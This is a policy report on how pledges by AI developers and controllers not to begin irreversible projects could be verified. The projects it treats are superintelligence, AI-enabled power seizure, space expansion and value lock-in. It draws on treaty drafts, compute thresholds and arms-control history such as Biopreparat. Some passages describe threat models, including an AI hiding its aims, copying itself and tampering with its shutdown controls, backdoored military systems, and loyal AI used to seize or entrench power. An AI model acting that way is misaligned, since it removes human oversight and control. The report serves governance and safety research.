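# Verifying pledges by AI developers and controllers not to start irreversible large-scale projects

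## What these pledges are and why a promise is not enough

A pledge not to start an irreversible large-scale project is a promise by someone who builds or directs very capable AI not to begin certain projects that nobody could later reverse. Examples include creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without other countries' agreement, using AI to take over a government, and occupying the solar system's resources before anyone else can reach them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. No regime exists for verifying these pledges. Most of the related technical work concerns the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, and covers only part of what such a pledge would rule out.

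The pledge comes from the controller, which is the person, company or government that can direct what an advanced AI system does, whether or not it built the system. A ministry that runs a model under licence can be a controller, and so can an official who has secretly gained personal control of it. An irreversible large-scale project is one that changes the world so much that others could not restore the options they had before. Size alone does not determine whether a project qualifies. A very large dam leaves most of the world's options intact, but a handful of people could remove many of them by changing whose orders an automated army obeys. The point of no return is the moment after which the other parties can no longer stop or undo the project, so evidence that reaches them later may be of no use even if it is accurate.

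### Four kinds of project

Building superintelligence without agreement, or handing AI research over to AI entirely, matters partly because it could make other irreversible projects possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, so research would speed up sharply once AI could stand in for researchers. A controller might then lose control of its own systems, since a model that hid its aims could copy itself and tamper with its shutdown controls. Or the controller might keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. Developers also treat the automation of research as a warning sign. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from Anthropic,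 which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Training makes or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for example to answer a question. Both use compute, the computing power that engineers measure in chips or in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days at full rate. The capability that a given number of FLOP can produce changes over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance, by roughly a factor of three each year according to figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. If that rate held, a pledge that set a fixed limit on training FLOP would, after two years, allow a training run equivalent to one nine times the limit when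 the pledge was made. Developers can also get more capability from a finished model by using more compute for inference, which a limit on training compute would not cover.

Seizing and holding political power has always required soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI loyal to one person could do those jobs instead. An attempt to seize power this way might come from people already in office, from a foreign enemy who had planted a backdoor in the military's systems, or from employees of the firms that built those systems. A company at the technological frontier might even build its own automated force. A pledge not to seize power with AI therefore has to bind people within a state as well as the state itself.

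Claims on space resources could shift the balance of power without any fighting. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are far more abundant in asteroids and on other bodies, so industry off Earth could grow far larger than industry on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the Russian state, which used better military technology to expand its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still derives power from that land. The first mover's advantage might be even harder to contest beyond the solar system. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output, and nobody who started later could count on overtaking them. Among other measures, they suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes out of the solar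 system, at least for a time or without wide approval.

The last of the four kinds of project is to make institutions or values permanent. It is the strangest, and the claim that anyone could do it needs an argument.

### How an arrangement could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers what an institution could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The institution could preserve its purpose exactly. Readers of a constitution have to guess how it applies to cases its drafters never imagined, whereas a stored artificial mind could keep giving judgments about new cases. Redundant copies would protect that mind from decay. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage at a given spot, the chance that two or more are wrong there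 is about 0.03%, and it falls exponentially as copies are added.

The institution would also need workers who stayed loyal for as long as it lasted. AGI systems could do all the work. To keep them loyal, the institution could repeatedly restart them from a tested original, or put hard questions to several copies with different experience and follow the majority. The institution would also have to survive its enemies. If it already held uncontested military and economic power, it could carry out enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

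*AGI and Lock-in* argues that past regimes are poor evidence that this must fail, because the causes of their collapse might no longer apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Coups succeed when the security forces join them or stand aside. Leaders also die and their successors think differently, though it is unclear how much this matters. The economist Bryan Caplan attributes most of the ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China to succession, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer.

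These arguments concern what is feasible, and Finnveden and his co-authors say little about how likely anyone is to try. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about loyalty, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen set of goals, and a system that keeps learning might drift from the goals it began with. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating. They would put the probability that stability for trillions of years is feasible at 20% or more. Pledges would be worth checking even if stability could last only fifty years, because an arrangement that held for that long could take away every option that people alive today have.

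Two parts of this argument make a pledge hard to draft. First, lock-in can happen gradually. A ruling group could secure a few decades of stability, then use them to secure some centuries, without ever passing a moment that an observer could identify as the point of no return. Second, some permanence may be desirable, for instance in basic rights or in a standing rule against locking in bad values. A pledge that banned every lasting institution would also ban the institutions needed to enforce it.

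### Hard decisions close together

These projects might all become possible within a few years of one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The first atomic test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think and negotiate at the old pace, so they have a tenth of the time to make the same choices. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

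This forecast rests on trends in computing and on AI soon replacing human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven, with rapid progress in mathematics and simulation, while slow experiments would hold back drug development and high-energy physics. But even a much smaller acceleration would make verification difficult, because new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate and inspectors need training. If a controller could go from permitted research to a decisive lead in months, the other parties would need to have agreed beforehand on what they may inspect and how they will respond.

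### Why rivals might sign and still cheat

Rivals have good reason to want such pledges from each other. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, gives an example with the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units of future resources, and the other is left with 1. The example values *r* units at log₁₀(*r*), so every tenfold increase adds the same value. Winning is worth 4 and losing 0. At even odds the gamble has an expected value of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If they agreed to share equally, each would get 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

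For a side with probability *p* of winning, the gamble has an expected utility of 4*p*, the same as receiving 10^(4*p*) units for certain. As the odds become less even, the gamble becomes worth more to the likely winner and less to the other side.

| Leader's chance of winning | Certain units worth the same to the leader | The same for the rival | Left over for a deal to share out |
|---|---|---|---|
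| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split suits both sides only while each has a chance of winning between roughly 8% and 92%. Suppose two governments sign sincerely at even odds, and one later comes to believe that its chance has risen to 95%. It would get 5,000 units by keeping the pledge, but the gamble is now worth 6,310 to it, so it gains by defecting. The threat of sanctions or a bad reputation would not deter it, because a state that has overpowered all others need not care about either.

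The result depends on valuing units logarithmically. A government that valued each unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and very slightly prefer it to the deal from the outset. Forethought's example also assumes that both powers are averse to risk and agree on the odds. Neither assumption is safe for leaders in the middle of a race, and overconfidence on one side would be enough to break the deal.

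A small extension of the paper's arithmetic, which the paper itself does not make, shows how verification can help. Suppose a party is certain to win if nobody interferes, but falls back to 1 unit if it cheats and is stopped. Keeping to the equal split is then the better choice if its rival has more than a 7.5% chance of discovering the attempt in time to stop it, which is a surprisingly low threshold. This result depends on the discovery coming before the point of no return and on the cheater losing heavily, because a cheater who merely goes back to the old terms has risked nothing.

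Timing is also a problem, because the parties do best to sign early, when nobody has tested the tools for monitoring the deal. The surplus they can share is largest when the odds between them are even. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* proves that this surplus shrinks on average as news arrives about who is ahead, because a shift towards certainty destroys more of it than an equal shift back towards even odds restores. Nuclear arms control has used satellites and on-site inspections to check a balance of forces, but the technologies for breaking out of an AI agreement could be easier to amass in secret. The paper also considers AI systems that would punish their own side for a breach, but these exist only as a proposal, and each government would still have to satisfy itself that the other's system did what its owner claimed.

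### Pledges that their authors can rewrite

A controller may also give up a promise openly. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, which it described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it put a rewritten version into effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge to pause was gone. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer stopped while others went on. It now separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry needs, and writes of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

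People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, point out that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether the company had ever promised to pause alone. Williams and Freund had doubted that it would do so, and on balance they prefer an open change to a commitment that nobody would keep. They also report that some people have lost trust in the company's word.

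Anthropic broke no agreement, because it had not made one with anyone else. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. The company publishes regular risk reports and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. But outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access close to that of an employee, would be one way to reduce the company's control over the evidence.

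Anthropic still makes a narrower promise in an appendix. As long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay developing a highly capable one until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Both conditions depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold.

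## Turning a pledge into claims that can be checked

The conditions in Anthropic's appendix at least concern facts that somebody could check, such as whether a competitor has a comparable model. The pledge "We will do nothing irreversible" gives an inspector no such facts to check, because it is about what a controller will decide in future, and even a sincere government can change its mind. The word "irreversible" is also vague, and honest people could disagree about whether it applies to a factory on the Moon or an automated police force. Conclusive proof that a project had broken the pledge would come only when it was too late to reverse the project.

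The pledge is also a promise that something will not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as ways to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Finding a secret factory would prove a violation, but inspectors cannot prove that no such factory exists anywhere, however many sites they check. They can establish narrower claims, for example that a particular building had no AI chips in it on a particular day. The drafter therefore has to replace the broad promise with several narrow claims, chosen so that a controller would find it very hard to carry out the forbidden project while all of them remained true.

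Arms control negotiators have long written rules around what they could measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) collect examples in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in support of a draft agreement they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped those tests at 150 kilotons, a fixed limit, though they could still dispute the size of an explosion. A later protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so the rule depends on the designer's purpose. Scher and colleagues point out that this wording does not prohibit testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

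### A pledge about space, rewritten

Suppose a government promises that "we will not start large-scale space expansion without international consent". The rewrite below is an original illustration based on arms control and proposals about AI. No state has agreed to anything like it, and engineers would have to replace its placeholder figures.

The drafter begins by naming the acts the pledge forbids. "Expansion" could mean a crewed base, an asteroid mine or a fleet of probes, and most of these would leave other countries' options open. The dangerous acts are building industry that can grow without supplies from Earth and sending craft to settle other star systems before anyone else can reach them. A pledge that names those two acts would not cover a space telescope, however large.

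The next task is to identify what the act requires. Industry that grows by itself needs an initial factory delivered from Earth, local material to process, and machines that can make most of their own parts. Before any of that, somebody has to pay for the designs and direct people or AI systems to produce them. The rule needs to cover one of these early steps, because a ban on further launches would not slow a factory that was already growing by itself. If a 100-tonne factory could double its mass every year, it would reach about 105 million tonnes in twenty years.

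The pledge also needs thresholds, and these have to work together. If a controller may send at most *L* tonnes of equipment a year beyond Earth orbit, and its factories there make a fraction *f* of each new machine by mass, its equipment there can grow by at most *L*/(1 − *f*) tonnes a year. With *L* at 500, the ceiling is 625 tonnes a year if the factories make 20% of each machine, 5,000 if they make 90%, and 50,000 if they make 99%. There is no ceiling if they make everything. A launch limit alone therefore would not cap the growth of a factory that can copy itself, and a limit on local manufacture alone would let a controller ship out as many finished machines as it liked.

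Some activity above the thresholds would be reasonable, such as deflecting an asteroid, rescuing a crew, or producing fuel for a return journey. The pledge should list these exceptions and give each its own limit on mass and equipment, because a controller could use an exception to hide a project that the pledge forbids.

The last term to define is "international consent", which could mean anything from a unanimous vote at the United Nations to the approval of one ally. One possible rule is written approval from two thirds of the parties, including every party that can launch beyond Earth orbit, with silence counting as refusal. The veto gives the spacefaring states a reason to sign, and the two-thirds requirement stops them from dividing up the solar system among themselves. Setting this up would probably take a new treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, states have never formally amended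 the Outer Space Treaty and have dealt with new problems in space by negotiating new treaties.

The pledge now becomes five claims, in which "we" covers the controller and everyone under its jurisdiction.

| Claim | Evidence that would tend to confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| We send no more than 500 tonnes of equipment a year beyond Earth orbit and declare each payload 90 days before launch. | Launch records, payload inspections and other states' tracking all agree. | An undeclared launch, or yearly deliveries above the limit. |
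| No facility of ours off Earth processes more than 1,000 tonnes of local material a year. | Plant designs, operating data and images of the site all fit the declared output. | Excavations or stockpiles too large for that output. |
| No facility of ours off Earth can make more than 20%, by mass, of the parts for another like it. | Inspectors compare its tools with its parts list before launch. | More machinery on the site than deliveries and the 20% limit can explain. |
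| We send no craft out of the solar system except listed scientific probes that carry no manufacturing equipment. | Inspectors examine each probe, and its path matches the declared one. | An unlisted craft on a path out of the solar system. |
| We have given no person, company or AI system money or instructions to prepare for a breach of the other four claims. | Budgets, contracts, logs of instructions to AI systems and staff interviews fit together. | A contract, a design file or a credible witness. |

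Evidence gathered for one claim can help test another. If a controller has delivered 500 tonnes to a site that now holds 800 tonnes of machinery, at least 300 tonnes were made on site. That is 37.5% of the total, which breaks the 20% limit even if every launch was legal. Checking the claim about money and instructions could give the earliest warning, perhaps years before a launch, but this claim is the hardest to confirm because well-kept accounts are weak evidence that no others exist.

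### Promises triggered by a capability

AI developers already use if-then commitments to make promises more specific. These have the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays its work if the safeguards are not ready. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. The commitment is triggered by a capability the primer calls a tripwire, which here is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. A developer whose model crossed this line could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model.

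The commitment is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when the danger will come. Someone who expects the capability soon gets safeguards soon, while someone who doubts that it will ever arrive expects the commitment to require little more than some tests. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would establish them. These were voluntary, and Anthropic later removed its promise to pause, which shows how easily a company can change what it has promised to do.

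The "if" is difficult to measure. Ideally, novices would try to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow that. Researchers could instead set similar but harmless laboratory tasks, or have human experts play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. In 2024 the most common method was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is near it. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or giving it too few tools, or overrate it because it has memorised the answers. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards once tests indicate that the capability is near. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification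 methods still calls evaluating frontier models a difficult problem, though it says testing might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress.

A space pledge in this form might require a controller to admit inspectors to all its launches beyond Earth orbit once its machines could make 80% of their own parts in trials on Earth. That would leave ordinary space programmes alone for longer than the five claims would. But the trials would happen in the controller's own workshops, so unless other countries already had people there, they would depend on the controller to report the result that triggered the inspections.

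Pledges about AI research face the same difficulty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the United States prepare to set thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm.

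### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit AI by capability. They chose computing limits because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing some models after training would be too late. Their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025 and no government has adopted, bans superintelligence and defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the parties would presume that any unauthorised development above the draft's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to show only that a run exceeded the limits without permission, whatever the developer intended.

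The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second in a standard number format.

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP of training | Nobody may exceed it. | It is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. |
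| 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Nobody may exceed it. | It prevents large modifications of powerful models that people already hold. |
| 10^22 FLOP of training | Developers must report larger runs beforehand and accept approval and monitoring. | Hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed innocuous. |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared, monitored facilities. | Few individuals own so many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and smaller clusters would be harder still to find. |

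The chip and training limits reinforce each other, as the two space limits do. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach the monitored range in about a week, but a banned run would be impractically slow. The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them openly. An agreement cannot stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making major changes to them. The draft also counts operations in two ways and applies the higher total, so a developer cannot lower a run's counted total by changing the number format.

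All these numbers are the drafters' best guesses, and better algorithms would gradually make them too lax. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a training run just under 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would classify each piece of research as banned or permitted under monitoring. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

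The draft's restrictions on training methods are vaguer than its computing limits. They cover methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed, and two experts could read those words differently. The rule for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is easier to check, because those runs may use only techniques on an approved list. Judging whether an idea is dangerous may require as much expertise as coming up with it, but an inspector can compare a program with a list.

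The technical body could grant exceptions, allowing safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology to exceed even the 10^24 limit. The United States and China would be the first members of the council above it, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but a council of fifteen that grants exceptions by a two-thirds vote. Ten members could therefore approve a dangerous project even if the United States and China both objected. Under the MIRI draft, either of those two could block such a project, but other countries would have no say unless they joined the council. The sister version also counts a monitored run as approved if the agency doesn't reply within thirty days, unless it asks for more time. The MIRI draft requires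 written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, which is the safer rule for anything irreversible.

### Claims about a particular thing

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine how goals for governing AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three ways to check such claims, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They stress that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that workable arrangements need more research and testing. Their approach does not commit the parties to a particular limit, so they could use it to check the result of a capability test, the size of a training run or the weight of a payload.

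Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes a typical claim of this sort, that a given set of computing hardware is running only inference and no training. The claim names an object and a property, and adding a time period, such as the month of June, would make it either true or false. The US and Chinese governments could both accept it without agreeing on whether superintelligence is near or what makes a project irreversible.

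The narrowness of these claims is also a weakness, because all of them could be true while the pledge was broken. A controller might run only inference in its declared data centre and train a forbidden model in another. In the space example, it could keep its own launches below 500 tonnes and pay a foreign company to deliver the rest. A set of narrow claims must therefore also include the claim that the declared list is complete. The parties could check this only by searching beyond the list, and they could never be as sure of the result as they could be about one building.

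### Harmless work and new routes

Any threshold on an early step will forbid some harmless work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The MIRI draft would let people keep using both models but would forbid anyone to train similar ones without an exception. A 500-tonne launch limit could hold up a large, harmless research base. The same thresholds could also miss dangerous projects if engineers designed a self-copying factory that weighed five tonnes, or if researchers found a kind of AI that needed few chips. Raising a threshold allows more harmless work but also leaves more room for these dangerous projects, and lowering it restricts both, so no single number solves both problems.

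The parties can revise the numbers. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test models from permitted training runs to learn what a given amount of compute could now achieve. Its director could immediately change the thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

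This is a good reply for harmless work. If a limit proves too strict, researchers lose time, and the parties can then raise the limit or grant an exception. But delaying a medical technology may mean lives lost, and Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits.

Revision is much weaker against new routes, because somebody has to notice the route in time and whoever finds it may have good reason to keep quiet. Steady progress gives warning, but the figures Scher and colleagues cite include one sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A country that benefited from a gap left by a new route could also use its council veto to stop the others from closing it after the first thirty days.

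Two changes to the usual drafting would help. The parties could make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, so that an emergency restriction stayed in force until they voted to lift it. They could also require consent for any method not on an approved list, as the MIRI draft does for its monitored training runs. In the space pledge, a controller would then need permission for a new kind of factory regardless of its weight. Both changes would forbid more harmless work, but the parties could later reverse a mistaken ban, unlike a launch of probes that have already left the solar system.

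Making the rules stricter only helps up to a point, because a party that finds them unbearable can leave. The Outer Space Treaty and the MIRI draft both require a year's notice of withdrawal. The MIRI draft would also require the departing state to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them under supervision. A space pledge would need a similar clause about launch vehicles and factories. Otherwise, a controller could build everything it needed within the limits, give notice, and launch a year later without breaking the pledge.

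## How a forbidden project can hide inside ordinary activity

A controller could do much of the work of a forbidden project openly, because the chips, staff, factories and rockets the project needs may be the same ones that a lawful business uses. A data centre that runs a chatbot could also train a superintelligence, and a rocket that launches telescopes could also launch a self-copying factory. Technology that can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes is called dual-use. An inspector who finds dual-use equipment learns that its owner could break the pledge, but not whether the owner is doing so.

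Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have agreed to limit many kinds of weapon. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 political science study by Vaynman and Volpe, explains why some of these agreements were much harder to reach than others. It examines 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves and divides their history into 29 episodes, because some technologies changed character over time.

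### Telling uses apart, and the cost of looking

Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses share development and production methods, where and how owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert it between uses. A battleship is easy to identify as military because no merchant ship has its guns and armour. It is much harder to tell what a uranium enrichment plant is for, since the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for a bomb.

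The second variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Integration matters because an inspector checking one thing also sees whatever is around it. Inspecting a nuclear power programme reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a drone factory could reveal trade secrets and the means of making many other military drones.

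| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Two episodes, both with agreements. Example: long-range rockets since 1970. | Sixteen episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries. Example: warships. |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Six episodes, three with agreements. Example: nuclear technology. | Five episodes, one with an agreement, which has no verification. Example: biotechnology since 1953. |

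States can cope with either of these problems alone. Peaceful and military nuclear work look alike, so inspections have to be intrusive, but states accept them because nuclear technology has few other uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear industry, but they raised no fears about the rest of its defences. Shipyards hold many secrets, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction.

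When a technology's uses look alike and it is deeply integrated, inspectors need to look closely to tell what it is for, and a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". One of their examples is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to show that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could disclose too much.

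Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, so the pattern is only suggestive. Their rocket case also shows that a technology can move out of the dead zone. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Parties to a pledge could try to bring about such a change by requiring permitted work to use recognisably different buildings or equipment, though no AI agreement has included such a requirement.

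### Training, inference, factories and rockets

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. Their data exclude components, such as microprocessors, and the means of production, although they thought most of these would be deeply integrated and have uses that are hard to tell apart. The table below is this report's own application of their two scales. It shows whether outsiders could tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, since that distinction matters for a pledge.

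| Technology | Could outsiders tell the uses apart? | How deep is the integration? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Partly. A large run occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks, but a forbidden run looks much like a permitted one. | Few organisations train the largest models, but the methods are valuable secrets and the models go into many products. | Dead zone, on the side nearest to nuclear technology |
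| AI inference | Hardly at all. The same model on the same chips can draft a contract or plan a coup, and a new instruction is enough to switch it. | Very deep, since companies, governments and armed forces all use it. | Far inside the dead zone |
| Robot factories | Partly. The buildings and deliveries are visible, but the same machines can make cars, weapons or more robots. | Deep, because many industries need the same machines. | Dead zone, though large outputs are hard to hide |
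| Launch vehicles | The launch is easy to see, but the purpose of the payload may not be. | Few organisations launch rockets, but satellites serve the whole economy. | Good prospects for limits on launches, dead zone for payloads |

Vaynman and Volpe scored long-range rockets since 1970 in the easiest category and space platforms since 1970 in the hardest, which supports the split in the last row. Training is more promising to verify than inference because inspectors would have far fewer places to visit.

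For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use a capability instead of limiting the capability itself. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That is useless against a project that nobody can undo, though it may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank. Verification of these pledges therefore has to work for technologies in the dead zone or find a way to move them out of it.

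Better monitoring tools may solve this problem, because the theory assumes that the tools stay the same. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They would use special hardware to check computations without exposing their contents. This forecast depends on equipment that companies have yet to build and install at scale. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited for AI-enabled weapons even after those five years.

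### Biopreparat, a weapons programme with a real business

The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. The United States had decided to end its own programme in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) examines why the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build up a large programme based on new biotechnology.

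Much of this programme operated through Biopreparat, which the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, nearly 50 institutes and production sites worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The defence ministry ran five more sites.

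Biopreparat's cover was convincing partly because it did make medicines, and by the late 1980s it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. Its plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk made civilian products in peacetime and could switch to weapons agents in a war. A visitor who saw fermenters producing something harmless would have been seeing the plant's ordinary work.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a centre of Soviet military industry. Western governments suspected a leak from a weapons site, while the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The dispute continued because other countries could not investigate on site.

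Insiders revealed far more. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists him as director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. He writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he had spent seventeen years inside the organisation and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work.

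After Pasechnik's defection, President Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit four of the institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits on both sides, describes them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties. Long negotiations over access had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, later confirmed the deception.

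### Why the 1992 agreement did not settle the matter

In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three governments' communiqué promised unlimited access, samples, interviews and recordings (Los Angeles Times, 1992). By May 1993 they had agreed on detailed procedures that restricted sampling and recording.

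British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of past weapons work, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapon-filling lines. They also found containment much stronger than the sites' current work required. Together with the earlier visits, these findings supported Pasechnik's account and were evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention between 1975 and 1991. They did not show whether Russia was still breaking it. Every site could serve peaceful or military purposes, and the teams found no "smoking gun".

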